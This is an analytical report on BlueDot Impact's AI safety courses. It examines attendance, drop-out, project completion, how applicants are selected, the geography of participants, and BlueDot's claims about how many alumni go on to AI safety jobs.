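BlueDot Impact said participants who needed to switch groups for a week had 10 to 30 to choose from, depending on the size of the course. Weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday, so someone away one weekend could attend on the weekend before or after.

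Participants in the March 2024 course made 1,052 requests to switch sessions, although one person could make many of them. Staff handled about 158 of these (15%) by hand, usually because no listed session suited the participant or the switching tool had failed. BlueDot later made people explain why they needed a manual switch, and requests fell. Jones acknowledged that some people might then have missed their session instead.

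Switching groups probably raises attendance over a whole course, since people who can't switch often miss the week instead, but it also weakens the groups. One participant in the March course counted only two or three regulars in a group meant to have about eight members. When BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in the June course, some had enjoyed visiting other groups, while others felt less connected there and were more hesitant to speak. Most of those interviewed said that learning in a group helped keep them going, so switching may make attending less rewarding for the other members.

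Attendance fell unevenly, leaving some groups so small that in June BlueDot had to disband them and move their members to other groups, often at a new time. Participants and facilitators complained. In one case BlueDot gave a group little warning and no chance to continue as it was, which Jones thought was probably a mistake. Merging groups can spare people an empty call, but it can also force regular attendees to rearrange their week, and some of them may leave at that point.

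BlueDot also tried removing people who had stopped coming. BlueDot Impact's older *Policies* told participants to attend every week and warned of removal only "in very rare cases". For the March 2024 course, BlueDot built an automatic system to help manage attendance by removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but a bug spoiled the trial. The system removed some people it should have kept, and may have kept some it should have removed. It also sent removal notices to the wrong people, who wrote in to ask what they had done wrong.

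Jones looked for an effect anyway and found no clear one. Absences fell by only 3% between the second and third project sessions, although removing inactive people should have produced a larger drop. Jones also had no reliable attendance record from an earlier alignment course for comparison. The trial therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a strict rule helps.

The biggest gap is that nobody has heard much from the people who dropped out. BlueDot invited several drop-outs from the June course to an interview, but none replied. Everyone it interviewed had finished the discussions. Their main complaints were about difficult technical readings, uncertainty over the project and faulty course software, and almost all of them were already very busy. Any of these could make people drop out, but interviews with people who stayed don't show whether they did.

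### Getting from the discussions to a project

Attendance in the March course fell most sharply between the seventh discussion and the first project session, from 74% to 54%. It had been 75% at the sixth discussion. BlueDot had just moved everyone into new groups so that people with similar projects could help each other. This left many participants with a different meeting time and a group of people they didn't know. Several facilitators called the change a mistake, and one said that the new groups were much less engaged and lost far more people.

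Some of the missing participants were still working. A few arranged individual meetings with their facilitator, and others preferred to spend the time on their project. But only 36% submitted anything, so most of the missing participants had stopped working.

BlueDot made several changes before the June course. It kept people in the same groups and gave them templates for planning and writing up a project, along with clearer instructions for commenting on each other's work. Facilitators asked participants to set weekly goals and then checked on them. Participants could also see good examples from March, which had been the most common request.

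In March, participants submitted about half as many projects as there were people at the last discussion. In June, the ratio was about three quarters. The timing makes BlueDot's changes a plausible cause of this large improvement, but BlueDot introduced them all at once and for a new set of participants, so it is impossible to tell which of them worked, and Jones was also uncertain.

To test whether staff feedback helps participants, BlueDot Impact randomly chose 41 of the June project proposals to receive detailed comments from its central staff. Another 40 received comments only from the participant's group and facilitator. Participants submitted 78% of the projects that had staff comments and 85% of those that did not. Judges rated 49% of the first set and 60% of the second as high-quality. Neither difference was statistically significant.

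The test included too few projects to rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation puts the effect on the submission rate between a fall of 24 percentage points and a rise of 10. But BlueDot had expected at least a small improvement and saw no sign of one, so it was reasonable to doubt that the staff time was worthwhile. BlueDot suggested that beginners' projects depend less on the idea than on having the time and skills to carry it out.

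The same test suggests where the June course lost people. Across both sets, participants submitted about 81% of the projects they had proposed. If nearly everyone who submitted a project had first sent in a proposal, about 62% of all participants must have written one. That is close to the 67% who attended the last discussion, so most of the people who dropped out later did so during the project work. Several participants and a facilitator said that 20 hours was too little for a substantial project, and some had trouble finding the submission deadline.

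### Comparison with open online courses

Anyone can enrol in a typical open online course and work through it alone, and most people who enrol never finish. Jones compared the March 2024 results with completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week online courses and 1–8% for 12-week ones. Those ranges come from 2012 research, and Jones added that later studies suggested a further decline by 2019. The ranges are best treated as a rough guide, because they are quoted second-hand by a provider that benefits from the comparison. Even so, the 36% who submitted a project in March is more than twice the top of the eight-week range.

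The comparison overstates BlueDot's advantage because the two kinds of course start counting participants at different points. An open course usually counts everyone who enrols, including people who wanted one lecture or were only curious. BlueDot counted people only after they had answered several open questions about their plans, won a place and sent in a timetable of free hours. Many who would have given up in the first week of an open course therefore never entered BlueDot's count.

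AIS Collab Germany accepted almost everyone who applied in winter 2023, but nearly half of the applicants dropped out before the first session. Excluding them from the calculation almost doubles the completion rate.

Jones also found that 7% of participants who found the March course through a web search dropped out, against 33% of those who clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement. The LinkedIn group was small, but the pattern is what one would expect if motivation on arrival matters a lot. Drop-out and attendance also varied with career stage, and professionals attended most reliably.

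One result weakens the case for a selection effect. The applicants BlueDot rated most highly were no more likely than other participants to attend nearly every session (28% against 30%), so its staff were apparently not very good at picking people who would persist. This does not remove the selection effect, because Jones could compare only people who had won a place, and the decision to apply may select for persistence more strongly than BlueDot's choice among applicants.

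The criteria for finishing also differ. Learners often have to pass quizzes or assignments to complete an open course, whereas the 74% figure is the share of people who joined the last discussion, a video call. The project figures of 36% and 50% are more comparable to open-course completion rates, although a 20-hour research project is more demanding than most quizzes. University tutorials may be a better comparison for attendance, since universities also select their students. Jones put typical tutorial attendance at 30–60%, so 74% looks good for a voluntary course.

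To find out how much the groups contribute to completion, a provider could accept more people than it has places for, then randomly give some of them a group and the others only the readings and exercises. The test of project comments shows that BlueDot could organise such an experiment, but no provider appears to have published one. Cohort courses keep a much larger share of their participants than open courses do, but until someone publishes such an experiment, it will be unclear how much of the difference comes from who those participants are.

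### Rates since 2024

All the completed rows in the table are at least two years old, and the courses have changed since. BlueDot Impact does not appear to have published a completion rate for any part-time or one-week course it ran in 2025 or 2026. Its blog posts from the first months of 2026 include advice for applicants and many participants' projects, but no course review like those of 2024.

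BlueDot Impact still has an attendance policy, which it describes as setting out "requirements and expectations", and still awards certificates. On its AGI Strategy page, it offers a certificate to participants who "complete the course" but does not define completion.

Other providers have published no more about completion. For AIS Collab Germany's spring 2025 round, 372 people applied, 312 were accepted and 236 joined a group, but the attendance and completion figures in its report are still blank.

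The 2024 rates are a poor guide to the current courses. AGI Strategy has five sessions instead of seven or eight, and shorter courses tend to lose fewer people. Jones suspected that one extra week lowered attendance in June 2024. The one-week version might lose even fewer, because anyone who clears five days for a course has already made a serious commitment. But someone who was ill for two days would miss 40% of the course and have little time to catch up in another group.

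Earlier project submission rates are even harder to apply to current courses. People now apply separately for the Project Sprint, so those who start it have already chosen to do a project. A high submission rate there would not be comparable with the June 2024 rate of 50%, which was a share of everyone who had started the course.

The missing definition matters for BlueDot Impact's most prominent claim about careers. In late 2026 BlueDot advertised that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. If 70% of the people who start a course count as graduates, about 18% of starters graduate and find such a role. If only half count as graduates, the figure is about 13%.

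## Who takes the courses, and from where

The most detailed public data on participants are about five years old and come from a survey at the end of the summer 2021 course. Respondents' median age was 24, and their ages ranged from 16 to 41. Men made up 82% and women 18%. By ethnicity, 70% were White, 11% East Asian, 8% of mixed ethnicity, 4% South Asian, 1% Black and 7% from other groups.

Only 83 of the 168 participants returned the survey, and they could skip any question. People who had dropped out were probably less likely to reply, so the results represent people who stayed on the course better than they represent everyone who started it. If 30% of the 85 missing participants were women, the true share of women on the course would be 24%. The 1% figure for Black respondents represents one person.

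The organisers noted that the share of women was about the same as among computer science graduates in the United States. It was lower than in Cambridge University's computer science intake (24%) and in the effective altruism community (27% in a 2019 survey). One participant said the guest talks made it obvious how few women worked in AI safety. The organisers added optional demographic questions to the next application form, but neither they nor BlueDot appears to have published the age, sex or ethnicity of participants in any later round.

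The *AI Governance Course* of 2024 was mainly for policymakers, policy researchers and people with technical backgrounds. BlueDot expected at least 25% of those it accepted to be none of these, but no count followed. The best list of locations comes from AI Safety Collab, the network of local groups. AIS Collab Germany reported where 234 participants in the network's 2025 course lived, including 32 in London, 15 in Paris, 12 in Berlin, 10 in Moscow and nine in Bengaluru. Abuja had three, and Kigali, Bishkek and Almaty had two each. The organisers had found most people through existing local groups, so the list partly reflects where those groups were.

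### How people hear about the courses

About 60% of the people BlueDot accepted for its March 2024 alignment course came through recommendations. Jones traced 20% of those accepted to the effective altruism community and 15% to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of it. Another 20% came through recommendations that Jones could not classify, and 5% through a mix of training programmes, research organisations and YouTube channels.

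In 2021 the organisers advertised the courses on AI safety mailing lists and to effective altruism groups. BlueDot Impact says that at the start of 2023 it still did no marketing and relied entirely on word of mouth.

People who came on a recommendation were also about 1.4 times as likely to get in as other applicants. They made up 51% of applicants and 60% of those accepted. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of the course on LessWrong, an online forum with many posts about AI risk, and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours. It accepted only 15% of those from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, and 14% of those who had clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement.

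BlueDot's staff did not consider where an applicant had heard about the course unless the applicant mentioned it in an answer. Jones suspected that applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did well because they already thought about AI safety much as BlueDot did and had worked out how they might contribute. Someone with no contacts in the field is therefore less likely to hear about the course and, if they do, less likely to know what a convincing application looks like.

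The higher acceptance rates were partly justified. Among participants from LessWrong, 30% produced a high-quality project, compared with around 15% of all participants. But the few people BlueDot accepted from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, attended more consistently than average. About 45% of them missed at most one session, compared with about 30% of all participants.

Advertising is the obvious way to reach people whom nobody has told about the course. BlueDot tried five platforms for the June 2024 round, including Blind, an anonymous forum for company employees, and DEV Community, a site for programmers. Jones reported what each one cost:

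| Platform | Per click | Per application | Per accepted applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | None accepted |
| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | None accepted |
| DEV Community | £9.73 | No applications | None accepted |

Clicks were cheap, but few of the people who clicked applied. One application took nearly 700 clicks on Twitter and about 45 on LinkedIn. Even on LinkedIn, finding one suitable participant cost about two fifths of the £550 that BlueDot hoped to spend per student on the whole course.

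The results were still much better than in March, when nobody who came through LinkedIn produced a high-quality project or impressed their facilitator enough to be singled out. BlueDot replaced all its adverts before the June round, and the costs in the table imply that it then accepted about one in three LinkedIn applicants. BlueDot can find people it wants by paying for adverts, but it has not published figures that would show whether they come from different countries or occupations than people who come by recommendation.

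### What gets an application accepted

The courses have become harder to get into. The organisers accepted about 65% of applicants in summer 2021. By April 2026, BlueDot Impact was turning away more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy, according to its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*.

Places were scarce in early 2024 because BlueDot could not find enough facilitators. Hiring Teaching Fellows eased the shortage, and Jones noted that BlueDot would then have to decide whether selection was meant to give every good applicant a place or to keep out everyone else. Rejecting good applicants should be a provider's main worry under the first aim, but some such rejections are acceptable under the second.

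BlueDot Impact (2024) found that four faults in applications accounted for 92% of rejections from one round of the governance course. The most common, at 37%, was a vague "path to impact", where the applicant had not explained what they would do after the course and how it would make AI safer. Another 32% misunderstood what the course was about, 17% had plans with too many steps between the course and any work on AI governance, and 6% gave goals that contradicted each other. BlueDot did not say how many people it rejected, so the 6% may be only a few people.

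BlueDot used invented applicants to illustrate the faults. A bank lawyer who wants to comply with the European Union's AI Act has misunderstood the course, which is about public policy. A lawyer at Ireland's data protection authority, who helps regulate Google and Meta, would be a good fit. An actuary who wants to change careers is convincing because they have spoken to people in AI governance and spent an afternoon estimating how much AI will add to cybersecurity risks.

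This advice is useful to outsiders because it gives them information that insiders already have. It also shows how much easier the form is for people with contacts. The sample answers mention GovAI, the research group Epoch, and two American fellowships that place people in government. Someone who lives near such organisations, or has friends who work in them, can easily name a concrete next step, while an equally serious applicant in a country with no comparable organisations may have much less to put on the form.

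By 2026 BlueDot Impact was asking applicants for evidence of action as well as a plan. It wanted people who were already applying for jobs, going to events, building things, writing, or talking to people in the field. It had rejected applicants from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word answers and accepted people with more modest titles who had already started. Anyone can write or build something, but events and conversations with researchers are much easier to find in London or San Francisco.

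The form had also confused people. In interviews about the March 2024 course, many participants said they had tried to guess what BlueDot was looking for. Jones reported that BlueDot responded with clearer questions and more guidance. Time is another barrier. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses?*, written when courses lasted 12 weeks, discouraged anyone who could not spare five hours a week. That is reasonable for a course built around group discussion, though it rules out some people with long working hours or children to look after.

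### Who did well in March 2024

BlueDot rated each application on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". It usually accepted everyone with a "weak yes" or better, plus some people rated "neutral", who made up a quarter of the March course. Jones later checked whether the people with the top rating had done better than the others:

| Result | "Strong yes" applicants | Other participants |
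|---|---|---|
| Facilitator singled them out as promising | 11% | 5% |
| Produced a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant. It may reflect applicants' real promise, or just that facilitators and application readers are both impressed by people who express themselves well. The rating was almost no use for predicting the two measures that depended on what participants did.

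Jones suggested that people with the top rating were often keener to learn and get into AI safety but also tended to be busier, and that these two tendencies cancelled each other out. The comparison covers only people who got in, so the ratings might still separate suitable applicants from unsuitable ones quite well.

Some evidence suggests that BlueDot rejected people it should have taken. In a spot check of a few rejected applicants, Jones found that they had since got into AI safety or were seriously trying to.

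Career stage predicted attendance better than BlueDot's ratings did. Professionals attended 7.6 of the 12 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5. Much of the gap between professionals and undergraduates came from people who never attended a session. Without them, the averages rise to 8.5 and 7.6, which implies that they made up about one in ten professionals and more than one in five undergraduates.

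Undergraduates also made a disproportionate number of the group-change requests that staff had to handle by hand. Jones thought professionals were more reliable because their working hours are regular, while students' timetables change from week to week. A professional who signs up for an evening course may also be more serious about it than the average student. BlueDot had seen the same problem with undergraduates on its pandemics course.

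The high-school students did badly, even though BlueDot had set a very high bar for them and tried to pick the most committed. A couple submitted reasonable projects. Only a few high-school students took part, and they had joined groups of undergraduates, so their poor results may reflect those groups as well as their age.

The ranking was different for projects. PhD students did best, with 27% producing high-quality work, while postdocs and professors did worst, at 6%. The PhD students' result isn't surprising, since they do research all day and can arrange their own time, but Jones had not expected postdocs and professors to do so much worse. They were most likely too busy, but Jones did not give the group sizes, and in a small group one or two projects could change the percentage a lot.

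Jones planned to give priority to PhD students in the next round, continue to favour professionals and take fewer undergraduates. This makes sense for getting good attendance and good projects, but less so for influencing people before they choose a career, because an undergraduate who attends half the sessions may have more career decisions left to make than a professional who attends all of them.

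### Participants from richer and poorer countries

BlueDot Impact reports having trained people in 110 countries, but a single participant is enough to add a country to that total. Data from the March 2024 course gives a better idea of how participants were spread, although Jones published it only to examine what "strong" participants had in common.

Jones counted a participant as strong if staff gave their application the top rating, graders rated their project high-quality, or a facilitator singled them out. Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the other participants.

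More than four fifths of participants in the whole course therefore came from richer countries. Jones did not say whether the GDP figures were adjusted for differences in local prices, so it is unclear exactly which countries count as richer. China's GDP per person, for example, is below $20,000 at market exchange rates but above it after that adjustment.

People from richer countries made up 94% of the strong participants and 81% of the rest, so people from poorer countries made up 6% and 19%. If a quarter of all participants counted as strong, then about 10% of those from poorer countries did, against 28% of those from richer ones. Participants from richer countries are still about three times as likely to count as strong if the assumed share is a fifth or a third.

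Jones offered three possible explanations. People in richer countries may have had a better education, particularly in communication and reasoning, which matter a lot in a project. They may have more money and free time to spend on their project. They may have better internet connections and equipment, and so get more out of the calls. BlueDot's staff had noticed that participants from poorer countries reported more technical problems.

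Language could also be an obstacle. Graders marked projects partly on how clearly they were written, which helps people who write English easily. In 2021, a few participants said a language barrier was one reason they found it hard to contribute to discussions.

The published figures don't show which of these explanations is right, although BlueDot probably had data that would have helped. If poor connections were the main problem, people in poorer countries should have attended fewer sessions or left more of them early. If the main problem was time or money, they should have attended as often as everyone else but submitted fewer projects. If it was education or language, they should have submitted as many projects as everyone else but got lower marks.

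BlueDot offered grants to improve participants' sound quality, partly because one bad microphone spoils a discussion for the whole group. It also offered small "rapid grants" for project expenses. The grants did not pay people for their time, so they could not help someone who needed to spend those hours earning. The rapid grant scheme has since grown. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 awards over a few months, averaging about $650, mostly to course participants and facilitators. The money went mainly on computing for technical research.

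Jones considered whether BlueDot should take an applicant's country into account and decided against it, because favouring rich countries seemed unfair and would add to existing inequality. Country would also be a crude substitute for things that might matter, such as a working internet connection, which BlueDot could deal with directly.

Another of Jones's plans could have had a similar effect by accident. The applications from strong participants were all clearly written, so Jones proposed using writing quality to decide borderline cases. There is a case for this, because people in AI safety often told BlueDot that they look for good communication when they hire. But clear writing was already one of the criteria for a high-quality project, so strong participants were likely to write well. And if borderline applicants from poorer countries are more often writing in a second or third language,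 judging them on their English will exclude more of them, even if nobody looks at where they live.

### Local groups that run the courses themselves

Local groups can reach people whom BlueDot would not accept or who would never hear of it. Some are much less selective, such as AIS Collab Germany, which accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in summer 2024.

Local groups don't need much expertise to run a course through AI Safety Collab. For the round that began in August 2025, ENAIS asked each group to copy an application form, publicise the course locally and talk individually with keen participants afterwards (*AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer Local Organizer Sign-ups Open*, 2025). Groups could choose a technical course based on the AI Safety Atlas or a governance course based on BlueDot's curriculum. They could also get free help with an advertising campaign if they paid for the adverts. The individual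 conversations may matter most for people without contacts, since they give each participant someone nearby who knows the field and can recommend them.

A group in Turkey modelled its five-week introduction to AI governance on BlueDot's course but made it shorter and updated the readings. Its report, *First Introduction Session*, records nearly twice as many applicants as places. Some participants (the group did not say how many) later won places on BlueDot's own courses, and others started projects or organised large reading groups on AI safety. A local course could plausibly help people who lack contacts, because finishing one lets them write a much more specific application.

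Other groups change the content more. The *APEx Programme*, a free course from a Nigerian group, takes four to five hours a week and has an optional opening week for people who know little about AI. It combines material from BlueDot with readings from 80,000 Hours, MATS and several other organisations, and relates all of it to working on AI safety from Nigeria or elsewhere in Africa. Each participant finishes with a written plan for what to do next, which BlueDot asks for when people apply.

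Some organisers keep BlueDot's curriculum as it is. In Geneva, *Preparing for Advanced AI* covers AGI Strategy in five sessions. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, Dillan invited people to study the same material together and organised the groups through an online chat server. Dillan had no technical background and wanted more practice as a facilitator. Courses like these cost very little to start, but they depend on a volunteer, and places where nobody has heard of AI safety are the least likely to have one.

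### Two accounts from outside the hubs

In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, Nnadi (2026) described taking the course as a microbiologist in Nigeria. Nnadi liked its emphasis on incentives, institutions and coordination failures, and the pressure to turn ideas into a project. Nnadi's main criticism was that discussions of AGI strategy tend to assume strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated government, which many countries don't have. A reader who worked on Korean-language safety tests replied that such tests have a similar fault, because people assume criteria written for one language will work in another.

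Nnadi's project came from this criticism. Health authorities can look for new diseases by testing sewage, but large parts of Nigeria have no sewers. Nnadi proposed small monitoring stations that would collect genetic material from the air and use AI to spot anything unusual. The idea was vague at the start of the course, but by the end it had become a plan to sample rural communities with a mobile laboratory. Nobody in biosecurity had shown much interest in it, and Nnadi used the article to ask for collaborators or someone to fund a pilot.

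Something similar had happened after Nnadi took BlueDot's biosecurity course. Most Nigerian barracks have central wastewater systems, and soldiers travel widely, so testing their sewage could give early warning of an outbreak. Nnadi applied for funding to do this but didn't get it. The laboratory already had a genetic sequencer but could rarely afford the supplies to run it. The course had reached a trained scientist who had equipment and a specific proposal but lacked money and partners.

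Milos Borenovic had a better outcome. In the BlueDot Impact podcast episode *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, he describes a childhood in Serbia marked by war and scarcity, and stepping down as a chief executive to work on AI safety. He calls BlueDot's courses his way into the field, and now has a senior job at Lucid Computing, which is working on ways to verify how AI hardware is used. He also had a doctorate in electrical engineering and experience running a company, which few newcomers can offer an employer. BlueDot chose to publish his story and has an obvious reason to prefer success stories.

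Nnadi was less sure of having found a way into the field. Nnadi said that someone reading the curriculum alone would miss the new ideas and community that a group brings, and that most people would enjoy being in one. But Nnadi was still working out how useful that community was, and felt that it favoured certain kinds of people and certain places.

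## How many graduates go on to work in AI safety

BlueDot Impact has published one follow-up of a whole intake. It covers the early 2022 alignment course, which Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi ran at EA Cambridge before BlueDot existed. BlueDot reports that 450 people applied and the organisers made 342 offers.

The application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. BlueDot judged from the answers that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It surveyed alumni in January 2024, and also searched LinkedIn pages, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. By May 2024 it had found 123 people working more or less full-time in the field, 105 more than at the start.

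BlueDot then compared these 105 people's work with their plans in January 2022. On their applications, 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they had a different one in mind or because they had done no career planning. BlueDot believes most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, though in its conclusion it counts all 20.

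### What the 123 people represent

BlueDot gives the result as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. More importantly, the 123 include the 18 people who were already in the field. Without them, 105 of the remaining 324 people, or 32%, entered AI safety within about two years. This assumes that all 18 stayed, as BlueDot's own subtraction does. If a few left, there were more than 105 newcomers.

The 342 people received offers, but some probably never attended a session. Including those who never attended lowers the conversion rate, so BlueDot's method is conservative on this point. But some of the 123 may also have dropped out early or never started. BlueDot calls all 123 "graduates", although it can only guess at attendance in 2022.

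BlueDot did not say how many people answered the survey. This makes the total only slightly less reliable, since staff could look up people who had not replied. It matters more for BlueDot's claim that the course helped the 85 find good jobs sooner, because the evidence for that is their survey answers.

The before and after figures also come from different kinds of evidence. Staff used what applicants had written about themselves for the 2022 figure, and searched the internet for signs of relevant work for the 2024 figure. A doctoral student whose research touched on safety might not have counted as working on AI safety in 2022, but might have counted in 2024 after writing a few blog posts about it. The search could also have missed people in sensitive government jobs, who often leave little trace online. Nobody outside BlueDot appears to have checked the classifications.

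The total covers every kind of AI safety work, and BlueDot gave no breakdown by occupation or employer. Some of the 123 may do research, while others may work in policy, manage an office or recruit more people to the field. The organisers of the 2021 course reported that "numerous" participants and facilitators had gone on to projects that encourage others to work on AI risk. Anyone who reads the 36% as the share who became researchers will overestimate that share.

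The size of the field offers a rough check on the figure of 123. Known AI safety organisations had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025, according to one tally. If growth was steady, they had about 800 in May 2024, and 123 people would have been 15% of them. That is a large share for one round of one course, but it is possible because newcomers had few other structured ways to start. The tally leaves out many academics and people at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety, and BlueDot may have counted some of them.

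BlueDot expects its later courses to do better because it has improved the teaching and graduates have more openings to apply for. But the participants have also changed. The 2022 course was for people considering technical alignment research, and its organisers accepted 76% of applicants. AGI Strategy, the course most people now take first, is open to people of any background, and BlueDot accepts fewer than half of those who apply. A lawyer who takes it to understand the subject may be less likely to change jobs than a programmer who signed up for alignment in 2022, but the stricter selection may favour people who are ready to move.

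### The cost of each new entrant

At £440 a student, 342 students cost about £150,000. That is £1,430 for each of the 105 additional people in the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20 who BlueDot thinks would not otherwise be there. If "most of the 20" means 15, the second figure rises to £10,000.

These sums are small compared with a salary. In 2025 BlueDot Impact advertised a salary of £60,000 to £100,000 a year for a job designing and running its courses, so £7,500 would have covered four to seven weeks of pay.

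Later courses cost more per student. BlueDot Impact put the figure at £1,200 in 2023 and expected it to fall to £550 in 2024. It gave these figures in an appeal for donations of $200,000 to $400,000, each to teach 400 students, or $500 to $1,000 per student. The table applies the 2022 results to each cost per student. BlueDot has not published a follow-up of the later students, so the second and third rows assume they entered the field at the same rate as the 2022 students.

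| Cost per student | Per additional person in the field | Per person BlueDot thinks would not otherwise be there |
|---|---|---|
| £440 (2022) | £1,430 | £7,500 |
| £1,200 (2023) | £3,900 | £20,500 |
| £550 (expected for 2024) | £1,800 | £9,400 |

All of these figures leave out the participants' own time. Respondents to the 2021 survey spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on a seven-week course. If all 342 people in 2022 had done the same, they would have spent about 11,500 hours, or 110 hours for each additional person in the field.

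The figures also leave out what happened between the course and the job. Someone who took the course in 2022 might have done a research fellowship, with a stipend and a mentor, before anyone hired them. The fellowship can also count that person as a success, so adding up the results of several programmes would count some people two or three times. Dividing one programme's costs by its number of successful alumni understates the total cost of getting them into the field.

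BlueDot Impact now funds some of the later steps itself, through career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. Even the smallest grant is about ten times what the 2022 course cost per additional entrant, so the course accounts for only a small part of what BlueDot spends on a grant recipient.

### What participants expected in 2021

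In a survey at the end of the summer 2021 course, participants estimated how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose from 57.5% to 68%.

Both answers came from the same form, so the 57.5% figure is based on what people remembered after the course. The organisers thought this would be more accurate than using the original applications, because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their commitment. But people who enjoyed a course may recall being less committed beforehand than they were, which would make the rise look bigger.

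At most 83 of the 168 participants answered. If their estimates were accurate, a rise of 10.5 percentage points among 83 people would mean about nine more AI safety careers.

In the same survey, about 42% of respondents had become more concerned about the risks of AI, 49% had not changed their minds and 5% had become less concerned. So a participant could finish the course more worried about AI without being much more likely to work on it.

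Facilitators gave lower estimates. On average, they thought 1.5 people in their group were at least 80% likely to pursue an AI safety career, which is about 30% of a group of five. Only 15 of the 28 facilitators answered. BlueDot later found a similar share, 32%, of newcomers from the 2022 intake in the field, although these were different people.

The participants' average estimate of 68% is nearly double the 36% of the 2022 intake who were in the field two years later. Some of the gap may be due to optimism and some to timing, since half of the 2021 respondents were 24 or younger and many would still have been studying. Pursuing a career is also easier than getting a job, and the next steps people listed included applying for doctorates, seeking grants for independent research and improving their machine-learning skills. The organisers planned to warn the next intake that AI safety was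 unlikely to be the best career for everyone, partly because there were so few jobs.

### The claim that 25% find impactful roles

BlueDot has made bigger claims about careers since the 2022 follow-up and explained them less. In November 2026 it still advertised on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It does not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain how it got the figure.

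Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, and Erwan's estimate of the whole full-time workforce, which BlueDot Impact quoted, is two to three thousand. If every impactful role were one of those jobs, BlueDot's alumni would hold five sixths of them at the high end of the estimate, and at the low end the 2,500 alumni would exceed the whole workforce.

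The most likely explanation is that BlueDot counts many roles outside that workforce. Its count might include civil servants who take on some AI policy work, people who begin three-month fellowships, and people who join AI companies in jobs that have little to do with safety. BlueDot does not say whether it counts alumni who are living on its grants. Some alumni took the biosecurity course, and their jobs may have nothing to do with AI.

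There are also fewer graduates than alumni. Jones found that 67% of participants in the June 2024 alignment course attended the last discussion. If 67% of all alumni graduated, there would be about 6,700 graduates, and a quarter of them would be 1,675 people.

Many graduates have also finished too recently to count. BlueDot Impact was already advertising the 25% figure in March 2026, when it had a little over 6,000 alumni. By November it had added nearly 4,000, and anyone who finished after May had not yet had six months to find a role. If 7,000 alumni had taken their course by May and 67% of them graduated, a quarter of those graduates would be about 1,170 people, still 39% to 59% of the workforce that Erwan described. The share would be well below that only if many of the roles were in biosecurity or outside full-time AI safety work.

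The 25% might also describe only the graduates who answered a survey. For example, if BlueDot surveyed 1,000 graduates and 100 of the 400 who replied had found an impactful role, it could report 25% while knowing of roles for only 10% of those it had asked. People with good news are probably more likely to reply. In 2026, an evaluator checked the published results of 17 AI safety training programmes and found that only two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their career figures.

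Repeat students are another difficulty, because each course they complete may start a new six-month period. Someone who finishes two courses in the spring and gets a job in the summer could count as two graduates who both found jobs.

The six-month limit makes the 25% even more surprising. In the 2022 intake, 32% of those who were not already in the field had entered it after about two years. For 25% of current graduates to find comparable work within six months, they would have to reach most of that rate in a quarter of the time. That is possible, since the field has more jobs now and BlueDot gives more help, but a looser definition of success would also produce the same number.

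### From "around 1,000" to "hundreds"

BlueDot's figures for alumni in relevant jobs have also changed in a way that is hard to follow. The percentages in the last column are simple divisions, except where BlueDot gave its own rate.

| Date | People trained | What BlueDot said about their work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 5,000 | Around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | 20% |
| March 2026 | Over 6,000 | A quarter of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months | 25% of graduates |
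| 2026 | Over 7,000 | "Hundreds" at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than 15% |
| November 2026 | Over 10,000 | "100s" working on making AI go well | Less than 10% |

The figure of 1,000 alumni comes from the same 2025 job advertisement as the salary above, and BlueDot Impact repeated it in another advertisement after July 2025. At about that time, BlueDot Impact estimated the AI safety workforce at 2,000. If all 1,000 alumni worked in AI safety, they would have made up half of that workforce and nearly all of the 1,100 people in the September 2025 tally.

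Later intakes also seem to have done less well than the early 2022 intake, which BlueDot chose to follow up. If the 5,000 participants include the 342 from early 2022, of whom 123 (36%) had AI safety jobs, then about 877 of the 1,000 people in high-impact jobs came from the other 4,658. That is a rate of 19%, even though "high-impact" probably covers more jobs than "AI safety". Many of the later participants had had much less than two years to find a job, so their rate may have risen since.

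By 2026 BlueDot Impact had trained more people but was giving a smaller, vaguer number for how many worked in AI safety. It wrote that hundreds of its graduates worked at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Its course page in November used a broader description, "100s" of people working on making AI go well.

These statements could both be true. Alumni in high-impact jobs could include pandemic specialists and officials who don't work on AI, and BlueDot may have left them out when it wrote about making AI go well. It may also have become more careful about what it claims. But "hundreds" normally means fewer than 1,000, so the number of alumni working on AI safety is probably well below the 2,500 a reader might infer from the home page.

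Even BlueDot's claim about three employers is hard to interpret. The September 2025 tally found only about 155 people working on AI safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the institute combined, though that was probably an undercount and all three may have hired since. BlueDot may also have named the three only as examples. If it meant hundreds of graduates at those three alone, some probably do other work, such as building or selling models.

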